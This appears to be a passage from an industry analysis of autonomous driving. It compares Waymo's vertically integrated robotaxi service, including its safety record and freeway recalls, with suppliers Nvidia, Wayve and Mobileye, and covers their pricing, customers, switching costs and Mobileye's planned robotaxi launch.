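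Reports differ on how many places Waymo serves. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists 13 operating areas, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) lists 15 metro areas. Both are below the 20 cities Waymo planned to reach in 2026, according to *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* (Transport Topics).

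### What Waymo makes and what it buys

Waymo writes the driving software, designs the sensors and makes its own detailed maps. Its sixth-generation system uses 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, fewer than the previous generation. Waymo also runs the remote support program, whose workers can give the software information about a scene while it keeps driving. Waymo says an independent audit found that this program follows industry best practice. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" rather than autonomous because so many people work behind the scenes.

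Waymo does not make cars. Much of its fleet is made up of Jaguar I-Paces, an electric model that Jaguar has stopped making, so Waymo had to fit its system to another vehicle. It chose a van from Zeekr, a Chinese brand that once bought SuperVision from Mobileye, and named the van the Ojai.

The change also needed approval from two California regulators. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry paying passengers. In January 2026 Waymo told the CPUC about changes to its driverless service and noted that the DMV had already approved the Ojai. Although Waymo owns its whole driving system, it still waited more than six months for the CPUC to approve the filing on August 14 (CPUC, 2026).

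In some cities Waymo relies on other companies for more than the vehicle. When it launched its service in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, passengers booked through Uber's app, and Uber was responsible for cleaning, charging and repairing the cars.

Vertical integration is therefore a matter of degree. Unlike Tesla, Waymo does not make its own cars, and in Austin it gave up the customer's app as well. It has kept the sensors, software, maps and remote support, where a change to one part often forces a change to another. Charging and cleaning are much easier to separate from the rest, so another company can do them without knowing how the software works. The vehicle is somewhere in between. Waymo can buy one, but it has to fit the sensors, connect its computer to the brakes and steering, and test the result.

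### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

Waymo's crash count comes from reports that US regulators require of every company with automated vehicles. It includes any crash in which someone was hurt or claimed to be, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, Waymo uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on ordinary streets.

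Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate twice. It raises the rate because the US road safety regulator estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
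|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Over 271.3 million miles, the overall rates correspond to about 180 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,020 for human drivers.

Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little between cities, but the estimated rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The percentage difference between Waymo and human drivers in a city therefore depends mostly on the human estimate. Waymo compares best in San Francisco because the estimated human rate there is so high, even though its own rate is slightly higher there than in Phoenix.

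Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

A Waymo is empty between trips, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. This must lower Waymo's injury count a little, but it probably explains only a small part of the difference. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82 percent less common.

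Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer injury crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind. These rear-end crashes made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo, and better software can prevent only some of those crashes.

### What the comparison leaves out

The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, many of them in old cars. This is the right comparison for judging how a city's crashes change when Waymo replaces average driving, but a sober, careful driver in a new car can't use it to judge how much safer a Waymo would be.

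Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Its main cities get very little snow, so the record provides no evidence about winter driving in Chicago or Oslo. The record also excludes freeways, because Waymo had too few freeway miles for a comparison.

Reimer objects that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 271 million miles were driven with systems it no longer uses. Mobileye used a similar argument in its 2017 paper on RSS to dismiss test miles as proof of safety.

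A large fleet weakens this objection for everything except deaths. Waymo's cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring of 2026. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance, and its cars have about three. If an update made the software as dangerous as an average driver, Waymo would probably see it in the crash count within a week or two. If a new version drove 14 million miles without a serious injury, which would take the fleet under four weeks, Waymo could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it beats the human rate. Waymo still has to test each version before release, because crash counts reveal a bad update only after it has hurt people.

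### Who else has checked the record

The most useful outside check of Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only those that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

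The institute found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent. It also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). This supports the idea that other drivers cause most of Waymo's remaining rear-end crashes.

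ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives crash-rate reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent in San Francisco, where Waymo's own injury figures look best. The two studies count different crashes, and police records may omit minor ones more often in some cities than in others. Still, the gap is wide enough to warrant caution about the percentage for any one city.

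Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported that, to get these results, the institute threw out about a quarter of the crash reports because they were duplicates, covered incidents off public roads or did not describe real crashes. Waymo was the only major robotaxi operator that volunteered the mileage data needed for such a study, so nobody could compare it properly with its competitors.

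The insurer Swiss Re studied claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than even the newest human-driven cars. Swiss Re worked with Waymo, so the study is weaker as independent evidence, but its comparison with new cars partly answers the objection about old cars. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan said Waymo now drives enough miles for direct comparisons with human drivers, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

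Taken together, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is strong. No platform supplier has anything like it.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Police1 reported that these made much longer trips practical, such as the 45 miles from San Francisco's City Hall to San Jose's airport. Within six months, Waymo's cars were driving into construction zones.

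On April 20, 2026, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing six incidents, including one from April 11, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*. In Phoenix, cars had driven past ramp closure signs. The committee stopped freeway driving in Phoenix while engineers worked on the software, but similar incidents followed around San Francisco, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Seven incidents occurred in May. In some of the 13 cases the software missed the signs, and in others it prioritized avoiding another hazard, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

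Waymo took its cars off freeways across the country in May, without disclosing details of the incidents at the time. On June 12 it filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). It began updating the software four days later, according to a copy of the federal record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

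Despite the repair, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three others on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 5, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Nobody was hurt in these incidents, and Waymo reported no collisions.

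On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless freeway operation, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on November 17. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To resume driverless freeway operation in California, it must show that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable.

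Days later, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Sinkewicz (2026) writes in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that one concerns closed freeway lanes and the other concerns manual traffic control. In the traffic-control fault, cars that had stopped for a police officer's hand signals sometimes started moving again. Rivers reported that Waymo had fixed one of the faults before it filed the recall and was still working on the other. The unfixed fault is presumably the freeway one, since the only remedy for it so far is keeping the cars off freeways.

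None of these incidents would appear in the crash statistics, although driving into a closed lane at speed is dangerous even if the lane is empty. Those statistics do not show how often a car avoided a crash only by luck.

### One repair for the whole fleet

Many of Waymo's recalls don't require anyone to take a car to a garage. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Every affected car had the new version by the time Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In April 2026 an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road it could not cross, and Waymo changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

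Owning its cars lets Waymo respond to an incident faster than a supplier could. Waymo sees the incident in its own data, its own committee decides what to do, and it can withdraw the cars from a road or a city without negotiating. A supplier has to persuade the carmaker first, and the carmaker may then have to reach hundreds of thousands of private owners.

But fast distribution was not enough to fix the freeway fault. Waymo could send the June update to every car quickly, but the repair was inadequate. Integration shortened the time between writing a fix and installing it, while the hard part was teaching the software to recognize every kind of road closure. Freeway rides returned more than three months after the first incident in April, and the problem came back within about ten weeks.

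One fault can also stop the whole fleet, because all the cars run closely related software. A fault on city streets could have closed the entire business, but this time Waymo lost only freeway driving, in five of its areas. Passengers can still ride on ordinary streets, though eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* noted during the first pause that trips may take longer.

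Platform suppliers have the same weakness, since a serious error in Mobileye's shared software could affect Volkswagen's vans, Holon's shuttles and private cars at once. Waymo can at least fix the software itself when a fault affects its service.

### What the service costs

This control requires a great deal of capital. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion from investors, including Alphabet, at a valuation of $126 billion. The $16 billion was more than two and a half times Mobileye's market value in October.

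Alphabet has reported Waymo's results as part of Other Bets, its group of younger businesses. The group's operating loss was $4.4 billion in 2024 and about $7.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 loss included a $2.1 billion charge for Waymo employees' pay after Waymo's valuation rose. Waymo is the largest business in the group, but the others also lose money, so these figures are a rough upper limit on Waymo's losses.

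Fares cannot yet cover costs at this scale. Shashua expects a robotaxi to take in $125,000 a year. A Waymo car making 16 trips a day would need an average fare of roughly $22 to reach that, which is plausible for American ride-hailing. At that rate, the whole fleet would bring in about $560 million a year.

If each car earned $25,000 a year after charging, cleaning, insurance, remote support and vehicle costs, Waymo would need 160,000 cars, about 36 times its present fleet, to cover $4 billion a year in development and other central costs. An operator, like a supplier, therefore has to spread development costs over many vehicles, but it also has to finance the vehicles. When regulators close a road or a city to its cars, it keeps paying for them while they earn less.

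Mobileye's operations bring in cash while its customers pay for the cars and factories. This business is much safer than Waymo's, but it has not yet produced a driverless service. Waymo's owner could afford to lose billions for years before the service reached its current size, and few carmakers or suppliers have shareholders who would accept such losses.

### Agreements with carmakers

Mobileye sells to carmakers, whereas Waymo usually buys vehicles from them. Zeekr supplies the Ojai, and Hyundai agreed in 2024 to supply its electric Ioniq 5. Toyota and Waymo plan to launch a driverless fleet of bZ4X electric SUVs in 2027, according to Motor1. Buying from several carmakers protects Waymo if one drops a model, as Jaguar did, or if US restrictions on Chinese car technology make the Ojai harder to import.

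The agreements let these carmakers sell vehicles without paying to develop a driving system. They also leave the carmakers in a weak position, because Waymo keeps the passengers, the data and the software, and can buy its next vehicles elsewhere.

When Waymo and Toyota announced a preliminary partnership in April 2025, they said they would also explore using Waymo's technology in personally owned cars. That spring Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, spoke of "future optionality around personal ownership", as quoted in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. If Toyota sold private cars with Waymo's system, Waymo would become a platform supplier and compete directly with Mobileye's Chauffeur.

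If Waymo put its system in privately owned cars, it would start with the best safety record in the industry but lose some of the conditions that produced that record. Waymo now chooses where its cars drive, cleans their sensors at its depots and updates the whole fleet when it likes. A private owner may let mud dry on a lidar, or want to drive to a town that Waymo has never mapped. The equipment would also have to be much cheaper than a robotaxi's.

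Toyota would face the same questions as Mobileye's customers, such as who is responsible for a crash and how much of the software its own engineers may change. Most of these questions don't arise with the bZ4X planned for 2027, because it will go into a fleet rather than to private buyers.

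## Nvidia and other suppliers competing for carmakers

Nvidia already sells driving systems to carmakers, as Waymo may one day do. The American chip company, the leading supplier of processors for training AI, competes with Mobileye for many of the same customers. A carmaker can buy only Nvidia's chip, as Zeekr did, or the chip with an operating system, sensors and driving software. Carmakers that write their own software often train it on Nvidia's data center processors, so Nvidia earns money from them too.

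### The Hyperion platform

Nvidia sells a platform for cars called Hyperion. Nvidia (2026) lists four parts: the computer in the car, an operating system called Halos OS, a set of compatible sensors, and driving software. Nvidia also provides a reference design that shows how the computers, sensors, network and safety systems fit together. Carmakers can copy this design, which Nvidia expects will shorten their testing.

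Halos OS includes finished safety functions that Nvidia (2026) describes as good enough for five stars in NCAP tests, which rate the safety of new cars. Nvidia also uses them as guardrails around the AI that drives the car. These functions overlap with Mobileye's main business, because once a car has an Nvidia computer that handles emergency braking, the carmaker has little reason to add an EyeQ chip for the same job.

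Nvidia supplies simulation tools to carmakers that develop their own software. One of these tools, NuRec, turns recordings of real drives into 3D scenes in which engineers can change what happens.

Nvidia calls Hyperion "level 4-ready". Like Zeekr's "L3-ready" label for the 9X, the label describes only the equipment. Somebody still has to write software that can drive without a human, and prove that it is safe.

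### Driving models that anyone can download

In January 2026 Nvidia (2026) released Alpamayo 1, a neural network that takes in video and produces a path for the car and a written explanation for choosing it. It has 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up 20 gigabytes, which is a lot for a car's computer to process many times a second.

Nvidia therefore calls Alpamayo a "teacher" and doesn't intend it to run in cars. A carmaker trains it further on recordings from its own vehicles, then uses its output to train a much smaller network that can run in the car, a method known as distillation. The carmaker still has to build and test the smaller network itself.

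The same release included AlpaSim, an open-source simulator, and more than 1,700 hours of driving data. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 51,000 miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in a little over two hours. The data is more useful than its length suggests because Nvidia included many rare and difficult situations, but it is far too little to develop a production system.

Alpamayo 1.5, released in March, also accepts written instructions and works with different camera layouts, which makes it easier to reuse across a carmaker's models. Nvidia says more than 100,000 developers had downloaded Alpamayo by then. Nvidia's *Redefining Auto Innovation With AI and Digitalization* presents a larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, with 32 billion parameters.

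The written explanations address a common complaint that nobody can tell why networks of this kind did something. They should help engineers find faults, but they are less useful as evidence after a crash, because a plausible explanation does not prove that the network chose the path for that reason.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to give the models away. It suggests that developers adapt them with their own data, combine them with Hyperion and its Thor chip, and test the result in simulation. Each step creates demand for Nvidia's hardware. Mobileye hoped for a similar benefit when it published RSS, but engineers can do more with a working model than with a set of rules.

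### How Nvidia's openness compares with Mobileye's

Nvidia is more open than Mobileye in three of the four senses of the word.

| Meaning of "open" | Mobileye | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Any carmaker may buy it | Yes | Yes |
| The carmaker may program it | Partly: driving style and extra programs, but not perception | Yes: Nvidia's driving software, another company's or its own |
| Parts connect through published interfaces | Mostly not, though it sells its imaging radar separately | Partly: sensors and software from many companies, but only Nvidia's computer |
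| Open source | No | Partly: the simulator and some models, but not the chips |

The second row matters most to a carmaker like Zeekr or BMW. An Nvidia customer can fix faults in perception software it wrote itself, but one that buys Nvidia's finished driving software probably has to ask Nvidia to fix them, as Mobileye's customers must ask Mobileye.

Nvidia's platform is only partly open in the third sense. Nvidia names Aeva, Arbe, Hesai, Omnivision and Sony among the companies whose sensors have qualified for Hyperion. A carmaker can therefore choose between several approved lidars or cameras, which should help it negotiate. But Nvidia controls the design these sensors must fit and makes the central computer. Software written for that computer would need at least some rewriting to run on a Qualcomm or Mobileye chip.

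Alpamayo's openness also has limits. Nvidia released the first version for researchers and promised "options for commercial usage" in later ones, so a carmaker has to check the license before selling anything derived from the model.

### Nvidia's customers and the cars on the road

Mercedes-Benz has gone furthest in adopting Nvidia's driving software. The two companies developed MB.Drive Assist Pro, which follows a navigation route on city streets and highways while the driver supervises. It has launched in China and North America. Mercedes plans to let selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich try it by the end of 2026 and to take German orders in the first half of 2027.

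In *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, La Rocco describes an October test drive through the city center. The car handled maneuvering trucks, cargo bikes and roadworks without the driver stepping in, but it once turned right so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around it. Mercedes and Nvidia call the system "Level 2++", a term no standard defines. Under SAE's definitions, it is Level 2.

On October 16, 2026, Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia extended their partnership to Level 4 automated driving, aiming for the next decade. One goal is chauffeur-style "robolimousines". Jörg Burzer, the technology chief of Mercedes, called Nvidia "our most important strategic partner in automated driving" (Zurvas, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*).

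The other large projects are at an earlier stage.

| Customer | What it takes from Nvidia | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| BYD and Geely | Hyperion computers and sensors | Level 4 vehicles, in development |
| Nissan | The same, with Wayve's software | Level 4 vehicles, in development |
| Isuzu and Tier IV | Thor chips | A Level 4 bus, in development |
| VinFast | Hyperion, with software from Autobrains | Level 4 vehicles for Southeast Asia |
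| Foxconn | Hyperion | Robotaxi service in Taiwan in 2028 |
| Uber | The complete system, including driving software | Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027, 28 cities by 2028 |

Hyundai also plans to use driver-assistance systems based on Nvidia's technology, according to IAA Mobility's *Nvidia Massively Expands Global Partner Network for Level 4 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Most of these partnership announcements came from Nvidia itself, and they do not include the number of vehicles each customer has ordered. Mobileye's experience with BMW in 2016 is a good reason not to assume that an alliance will lead to a product.

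Geely buys from both suppliers. It uses EyeQ chips in many of the cars it exports and Nvidia's platform for its Level 4 plans.

Uber uses even more suppliers. In Los Angeles, it expects to offer both Nvidia's robotaxis and Volkswagen's Mobileye-equipped vans in 2027. It works with Wayve in London, has Waymo's cars on its app in Austin and Atlanta, and planned to start a service in Munich with Autobrains by the end of 2026. This is fairly easy for a ride-hailing company because its app can send a different supplier's car for each trip, whereas a carmaker has to choose one system for each car it builds.

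### Wayve and the sale of software alone

Wayve, founded in 2017, supplies driving software but makes no chips or cars. The software is a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving decisions. Tesla uses a similar method, but only with its own cameras and computers. Wayve designs its software to work with many combinations of sensors and chips, so the company can offer it to almost any carmaker.

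Carmakers that use Wayve's software have a choice of chip. Qualcomm offers the software with its Snapdragon Ride platform (Qualcomm, 2026), and Wayve's next development vehicles will use Nvidia's Thor, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Mobileye's customers have only one source for both chip and software.

Wayve also doesn't use prepared maps, so its software has to work out from the sensors alone what a Mobileye car can look up. Wayve can therefore test in a new city without mapping it first, and it says it has done so in hundreds of cities. That is attractive to a carmaker that sells worldwide, although driving under human supervision is much easier than driving without it.

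Wayve signed three agreements for private cars in the nine months to September 2026, according to *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (Musa, 2026). None of these cars is on sale yet.

- Nissan plans to use the software in the Elgrand, a van for the Japanese market, in the year to March 2028.
- Stellantis will start with a supervised, hands-free system for highways and cities in North America in 2028.
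- Mercedes will add city and highway assistance to future models within two years.

All three carmakers also invested in Wayve in February 2026, as did Nvidia, Microsoft and Uber, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, another investor. The round valued Wayve at $8.6 billion. Mobileye's stock market value was about $8 billion in early 2026, and its 2025 revenue was $1.9 billion. Private and public valuations are hard to compare, but investors evidently valued Wayve's prospects about as highly as Mobileye's whole business.

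Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called Wayve's system the "most advanced" but said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions", according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Nissan was still assessing its approach to safety in July. Mobileye's customers cannot inspect its perception software either, but they have more to check than Wayve's customers do, because Mobileye can show them separate results for pedestrians, lanes and signs.

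Wayve answers that its network also maps the risks around the car and identifies safe paths. It says that rules written in advance become "brittle" in unusual situations. Waymo, which uses both methods, says that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects such models to be quicker to develop but would not call either approach safer. The dispute has few practical consequences for now because all three agreements begin with driver-supervised systems. Wayve's rides with Uber in London, which started on September 3, are also supervised.

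The Mercedes agreement is perhaps the most interesting of the three, because Mercedes already had a similar system from Nvidia. Popa (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*, reports that the engineers connected Wayve's software to Mercedes's own hardware, operating system and map interfaces. Mercedes thus controls the layer that any driving software has to fit, and can run two suppliers' products on it. Three weeks later it extended its partnership with Nvidia, so it has an alternative to each supplier.

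### Mobileye's share of basic driver assistance

This competition is mostly over advanced systems, and Mobileye is still very strong in basic driver assistance. Preimesberger reported that when Intel bought the company in 2017, the research firm IHS put Mobileye's share of the world market for driver-assistance systems at about 70 percent.

Mobileye shipped 35.7 million systems in 2025, enough for about 40 percent of the roughly 90 million cars and other light vehicles built each year. Its share of the driver-assistance market is higher, because some new cars still have no such system. But that share would match the 70 percent of 2017 only if about 51 million new vehicles had driver assistance. The true number was probably larger, so Mobileye's share has probably fallen since 2017, although the market is now much bigger.

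EyeQ shipments grew 11 percent in the first nine months of 2026, although carmakers built slightly fewer cars. That increase probably overstates the growth in demand, because Tier 1 customers were partly rebuilding the stocks they had run down in 2025. Mobileye's revenue grew 27 percent in the first quarter, barely changed in the second and fell slightly in the third.

### Large customers and new orders

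Mobileye depends heavily on a few buyers. One customer, which Mobileye does not name in its annual filing, provided 30 percent of its revenue in 2025, or about $570 million, up from 27 percent in 2024. Higher sales to that customer accounted for roughly half of Mobileye's revenue growth in 2025. The customer is probably a Tier 1 supplier rather than a carmaker, since Mobileye sells most of its chips through Tier 1 suppliers.

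That makes the risk a little smaller than it looks, because a Tier 1 supplier buys chips for several carmakers, and they are unlikely to all leave at once. But such a large buyer can press for lower prices.

In 2025 Mobileye won repeat orders for basic systems from all ten of its largest customers and added two new customers. Its larger recent orders are for systems one level up, and have come from Mahindra, Stellantis and two Asian groups. In January 2026 Mobileye announced another, from a large US carmaker that had chosen Surround ADAS for many models at different prices.

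Mobileye expected its first two Surround ADAS customers, the US carmaker and the Volkswagen group, to take 19 million units in total. At around $70 each, gross profit would be about $1.3 billion over the life of the programs. Spread over several years, that is modest for a company that spends over $1 billion a year on research and development. The volumes are the carmakers' own projections, as in Mobileye's other forecasts.

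Cost explains much of this success. On Mobileye's January earnings call, Shashua said that carmakers want to put safety functions and hands-free highway driving on a single computer to keep the system cheap. By contrast, AutoPacific's *Qualcomm’s Collaboration with Wayve Counters Nvidia’s L4 Autonomy Efforts* describes Nvidia's strategy as developing systems that need a lot of computing power and expecting them to spread to cheaper cars later. Until that happens, Qualcomm and the Chinese suppliers are more likely than Nvidia to be Mobileye's closest rivals in ordinary cars.

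Stellantis chose Wayve to supply its hands-free system in May and chose Mobileye's improved basic system in July. The Wayve program is very likely the one that Shashua told analysts had gone to other suppliers, and which he described as low-volume, later and riskier. He had a point about the volumes, but carmakers introduce new technology in small programs first, and a supplier that does well there will be in a good position to bid for the large ones.

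### Are prices falling?

When Intel bought Mobileye in 2017, the investor Paul Asel told Preimesberger that the sale might be timely because many new entrants would put pressure on Mobileye's prices. The company's average price per system shows little sign of that pressure. It rose from $50.00 to $50.80 in the year to the end of 2025, mainly because of SuperVision, while the price of EyeQ chips alone fell slightly.

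Growing sales to Chinese carmakers can lower the average chip price without anyone getting a discount. Suppose a supplier sells nine chips at $50 and one at $40, for an average of $49. If it then sells eight at $50 and two at $40, the average drops to $48.

Yet competition may explain the lower price in China, since Chinese carmakers can choose between several local suppliers. They may also buy simpler versions, so the prices aren't directly comparable. If Horizon or another Chinese company becomes established in Europe, carmakers there could ask for similar prices.

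Mobileye appears to take the threat more seriously than it did. In July 2026 it included "increased competition from emerging chip manufacturers and OEMs" among the risks it lists for investors. The January list had mentioned only its general ability to compete. The company also warned that it may have to accept lower prices if conditions worsen between a carmaker's request for a quotation and its order.

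Mobileye's margins show no sign of a price war so far. On its adjusted figures, it still keeps two thirds of its revenue after the direct cost of its products, which a supplier under severe pressure would not usually manage.

Carmakers seem to be in a stronger position when buying advanced systems. Cost reportedly helped Wayve beat Nvidia at Volkswagen, and Shashua's promise of a cheaper SuperVision suggests the current price is too high for many buyers.

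Nvidia could afford to charge carmakers very little. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. Cars, games and everything else brought in the remaining 7 percent. Its operating expenses that quarter were about eight times what Mobileye spent on research and development in all of 2025. Mobileye expects roughly $200 million in research grants for 2026 under a new Israeli law, but that does little to narrow the gap.

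The same figures should make carmakers cautious. Nvidia can run its car business at a loss for years to win customers, but it can also neglect that business without much effect on its profits. Mobileye depends too heavily on its car business to do either, although Mentee may distract it.

### The cost of switching

Switching suppliers takes a carmaker much longer than building a working prototype. Stellantis and Wayve had an internal prototype running in under two months, according to Particle.news' *Stellantis to Use Wayve AI for Hands‑Free Driving*. The first production car is due in 2028, at least a year and a half after the prototype.

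Most of that time goes into validation, or showing that the system is safe in a particular car. Engineers have to test it with that car's brakes, steering and tires, in heat and snow, and in every country where the carmaker plans to sell it. Little of this evidence applies to a new supplier's system, because its software is different.

The position of the sensors also makes it harder to switch suppliers. A camera behind the windshield of a van sees the road from higher up than one in a sports car, and a network trained on one view may do worse with the other. Moving a camera or radar can mean changing a bumper, the wiring or the mounting behind the glass. A carmaker can avoid some of this work if the new supplier accepts the existing sensors, which is why Wayve and Nvidia both advertise their flexibility.

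An example with invented numbers shows why carmakers rarely switch suppliers of basic systems. Suppose a carmaker has to spend $50 million to fit and test a new supplier's system, and will sell 2 million cars with it over the next four years. Switching then costs $25 per car. If Mobileye charges $50 per car, a competitor must offer an equivalent system for $25 to match it.

Switching adds less cost when the carmaker is designing a new model, because it would have to test a system even if it stayed with Mobileye. If staying would cost $30 million, switching costs only $20 million more, or $10 per car, which a rival can offset with a 20 percent discount. Suppliers therefore compete mostly in the months before each new generation, and one that loses may wait four to six years for its next chance.

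Advanced systems cost far more to validate, but a competitor can also offer a larger discount on them. A 10 percent discount on a $1,200 system is $120 per car, more than twice the price of a basic chip. The technology also changes faster, so carmakers have to test again sooner. Consistent with this, Mobileye's ten largest customers all reordered basic systems, while BMW and Zeekr changed suppliers for their advanced ones.

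Data can make it even harder for a carmaker to switch suppliers, as Mobileye's map does. Wayve's customers would not lose a map, but if recordings from their cars help train a network that Wayve owns, they cannot easily take that training to another supplier. A carmaker that adapts Alpamayo with its own recordings should find switching easier because it does the training itself, as long as the license lets it keep and use the adapted model.

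### Many suppliers, few computers

Carmakers have more driving software to choose from than they did in 2017, and large ones are taking advantage of that. Mercedes, Stellantis and Volkswagen each have at least two suppliers. They also maintain their own operating systems or electronic platforms. These are expensive, as Volkswagen found with Cariad, but they let a carmaker change its driving software when a contract ends without redesigning everything beneath it.

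Carmakers have far fewer computers to choose from. Outside China, the main sellers of chips powerful enough for advanced systems are Nvidia, Qualcomm and Mobileye. Several of the software suppliers that compete with Nvidia also depend on it. Wayve, in which Nvidia owns shares, trains its network on Nvidia's processors and plans to use Thor. Autobrains and Tier IV also build on Nvidia's platform. According to Gasgoo, even Mobileye's robotics business, Mentee, uses Nvidia's Isaac tools.

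Carmakers could therefore have competing software to choose from and still grow more dependent on one hardware maker. If most driving software runs best on Nvidia's computers, Nvidia could raise its prices or favor its own software, and carmakers would find it hard to leave. They would be in much the same position as the personal computer makers. Nvidia is still trying to win customers, and Qualcomm gives carmakers an alternative. Wayve's work with both chip companies helps keep that alternative open, which is useful to carmakers even if they never buy a Qualcomm chip.

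Smaller carmakers have less protection against dependence on a supplier. Mahindra ordered both Surround ADAS and SuperVision from Mobileye, which gives it advanced functions without employing thousands of software engineers. If it doesn't develop its own platform, it will have to redo much of the integration work to change suppliers, which will give Mobileye a stronger position when they negotiate the next contract.

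## Mobileye's plan to run its own robotaxis

Mobileye competes with Nvidia, Qualcomm and Wayve to supply carmakers' next models, but it can start a ride service without winning an order from a carmaker. On June 16, 2026, Mobileye (2026) announced that it would launch one in a large US city in 2027 and own the whole business. It plans to introduce about 100 driverless cars in stages that year and, if they do well, aims to have about 17,000 over the following five years. Mobileye will also keep supplying Drive, its driverless system, to other companies. Its shares rose about 6 percent on the news, according to Quartz.

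### What Mobileye has to add

Mobileye has the driving system but has yet to run it without a safety driver. It needs other companies for much of the rest of a robotaxi service.

| Part of the service | Where Mobileye plans to get it |
|---|---|
| Driving system | Its own Drive |
| Vehicles | A manufacturer whose cars are ready for a self-driving system |
| Fitting the sensors and computers | An outside installer |
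| Depots and local logistics | Outside fleet operators |
| Remote support | Moovit's control software, connected to a remote-operation system |
| Booking app and fleet management | Moovit, its subsidiary |

In July Mobileye was in talks with possible suppliers of vehicles, installation and fleet logistics, but it did not name any. The company calls the business "vertically integrated", which here means that it controls the service even if other companies do some of the work. Waymo also buys its vehicles, and in some cities leaves cleaning and charging to Uber.

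Amnon Shashua, the departing chief executive, told analysts in July that the most important change was taking responsibility for each car as it leaves the installer's workshop, fully tested and ready to drive itself. Mobileye could then operate the car, place it on another company's ride-hailing platform, or sell it to an operator and still receive a share of the fares.

Volkswagen vouches for Mobileye's driving software in the ID. Buzz AD. In its own service, Mobileye would have to vouch for brakes and steering that another company designed. It would also need many more people where the cars operate. "If we have a robotaxi in the US - we should be there," Shashua told employees, according to Globes.

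### Moovit's part

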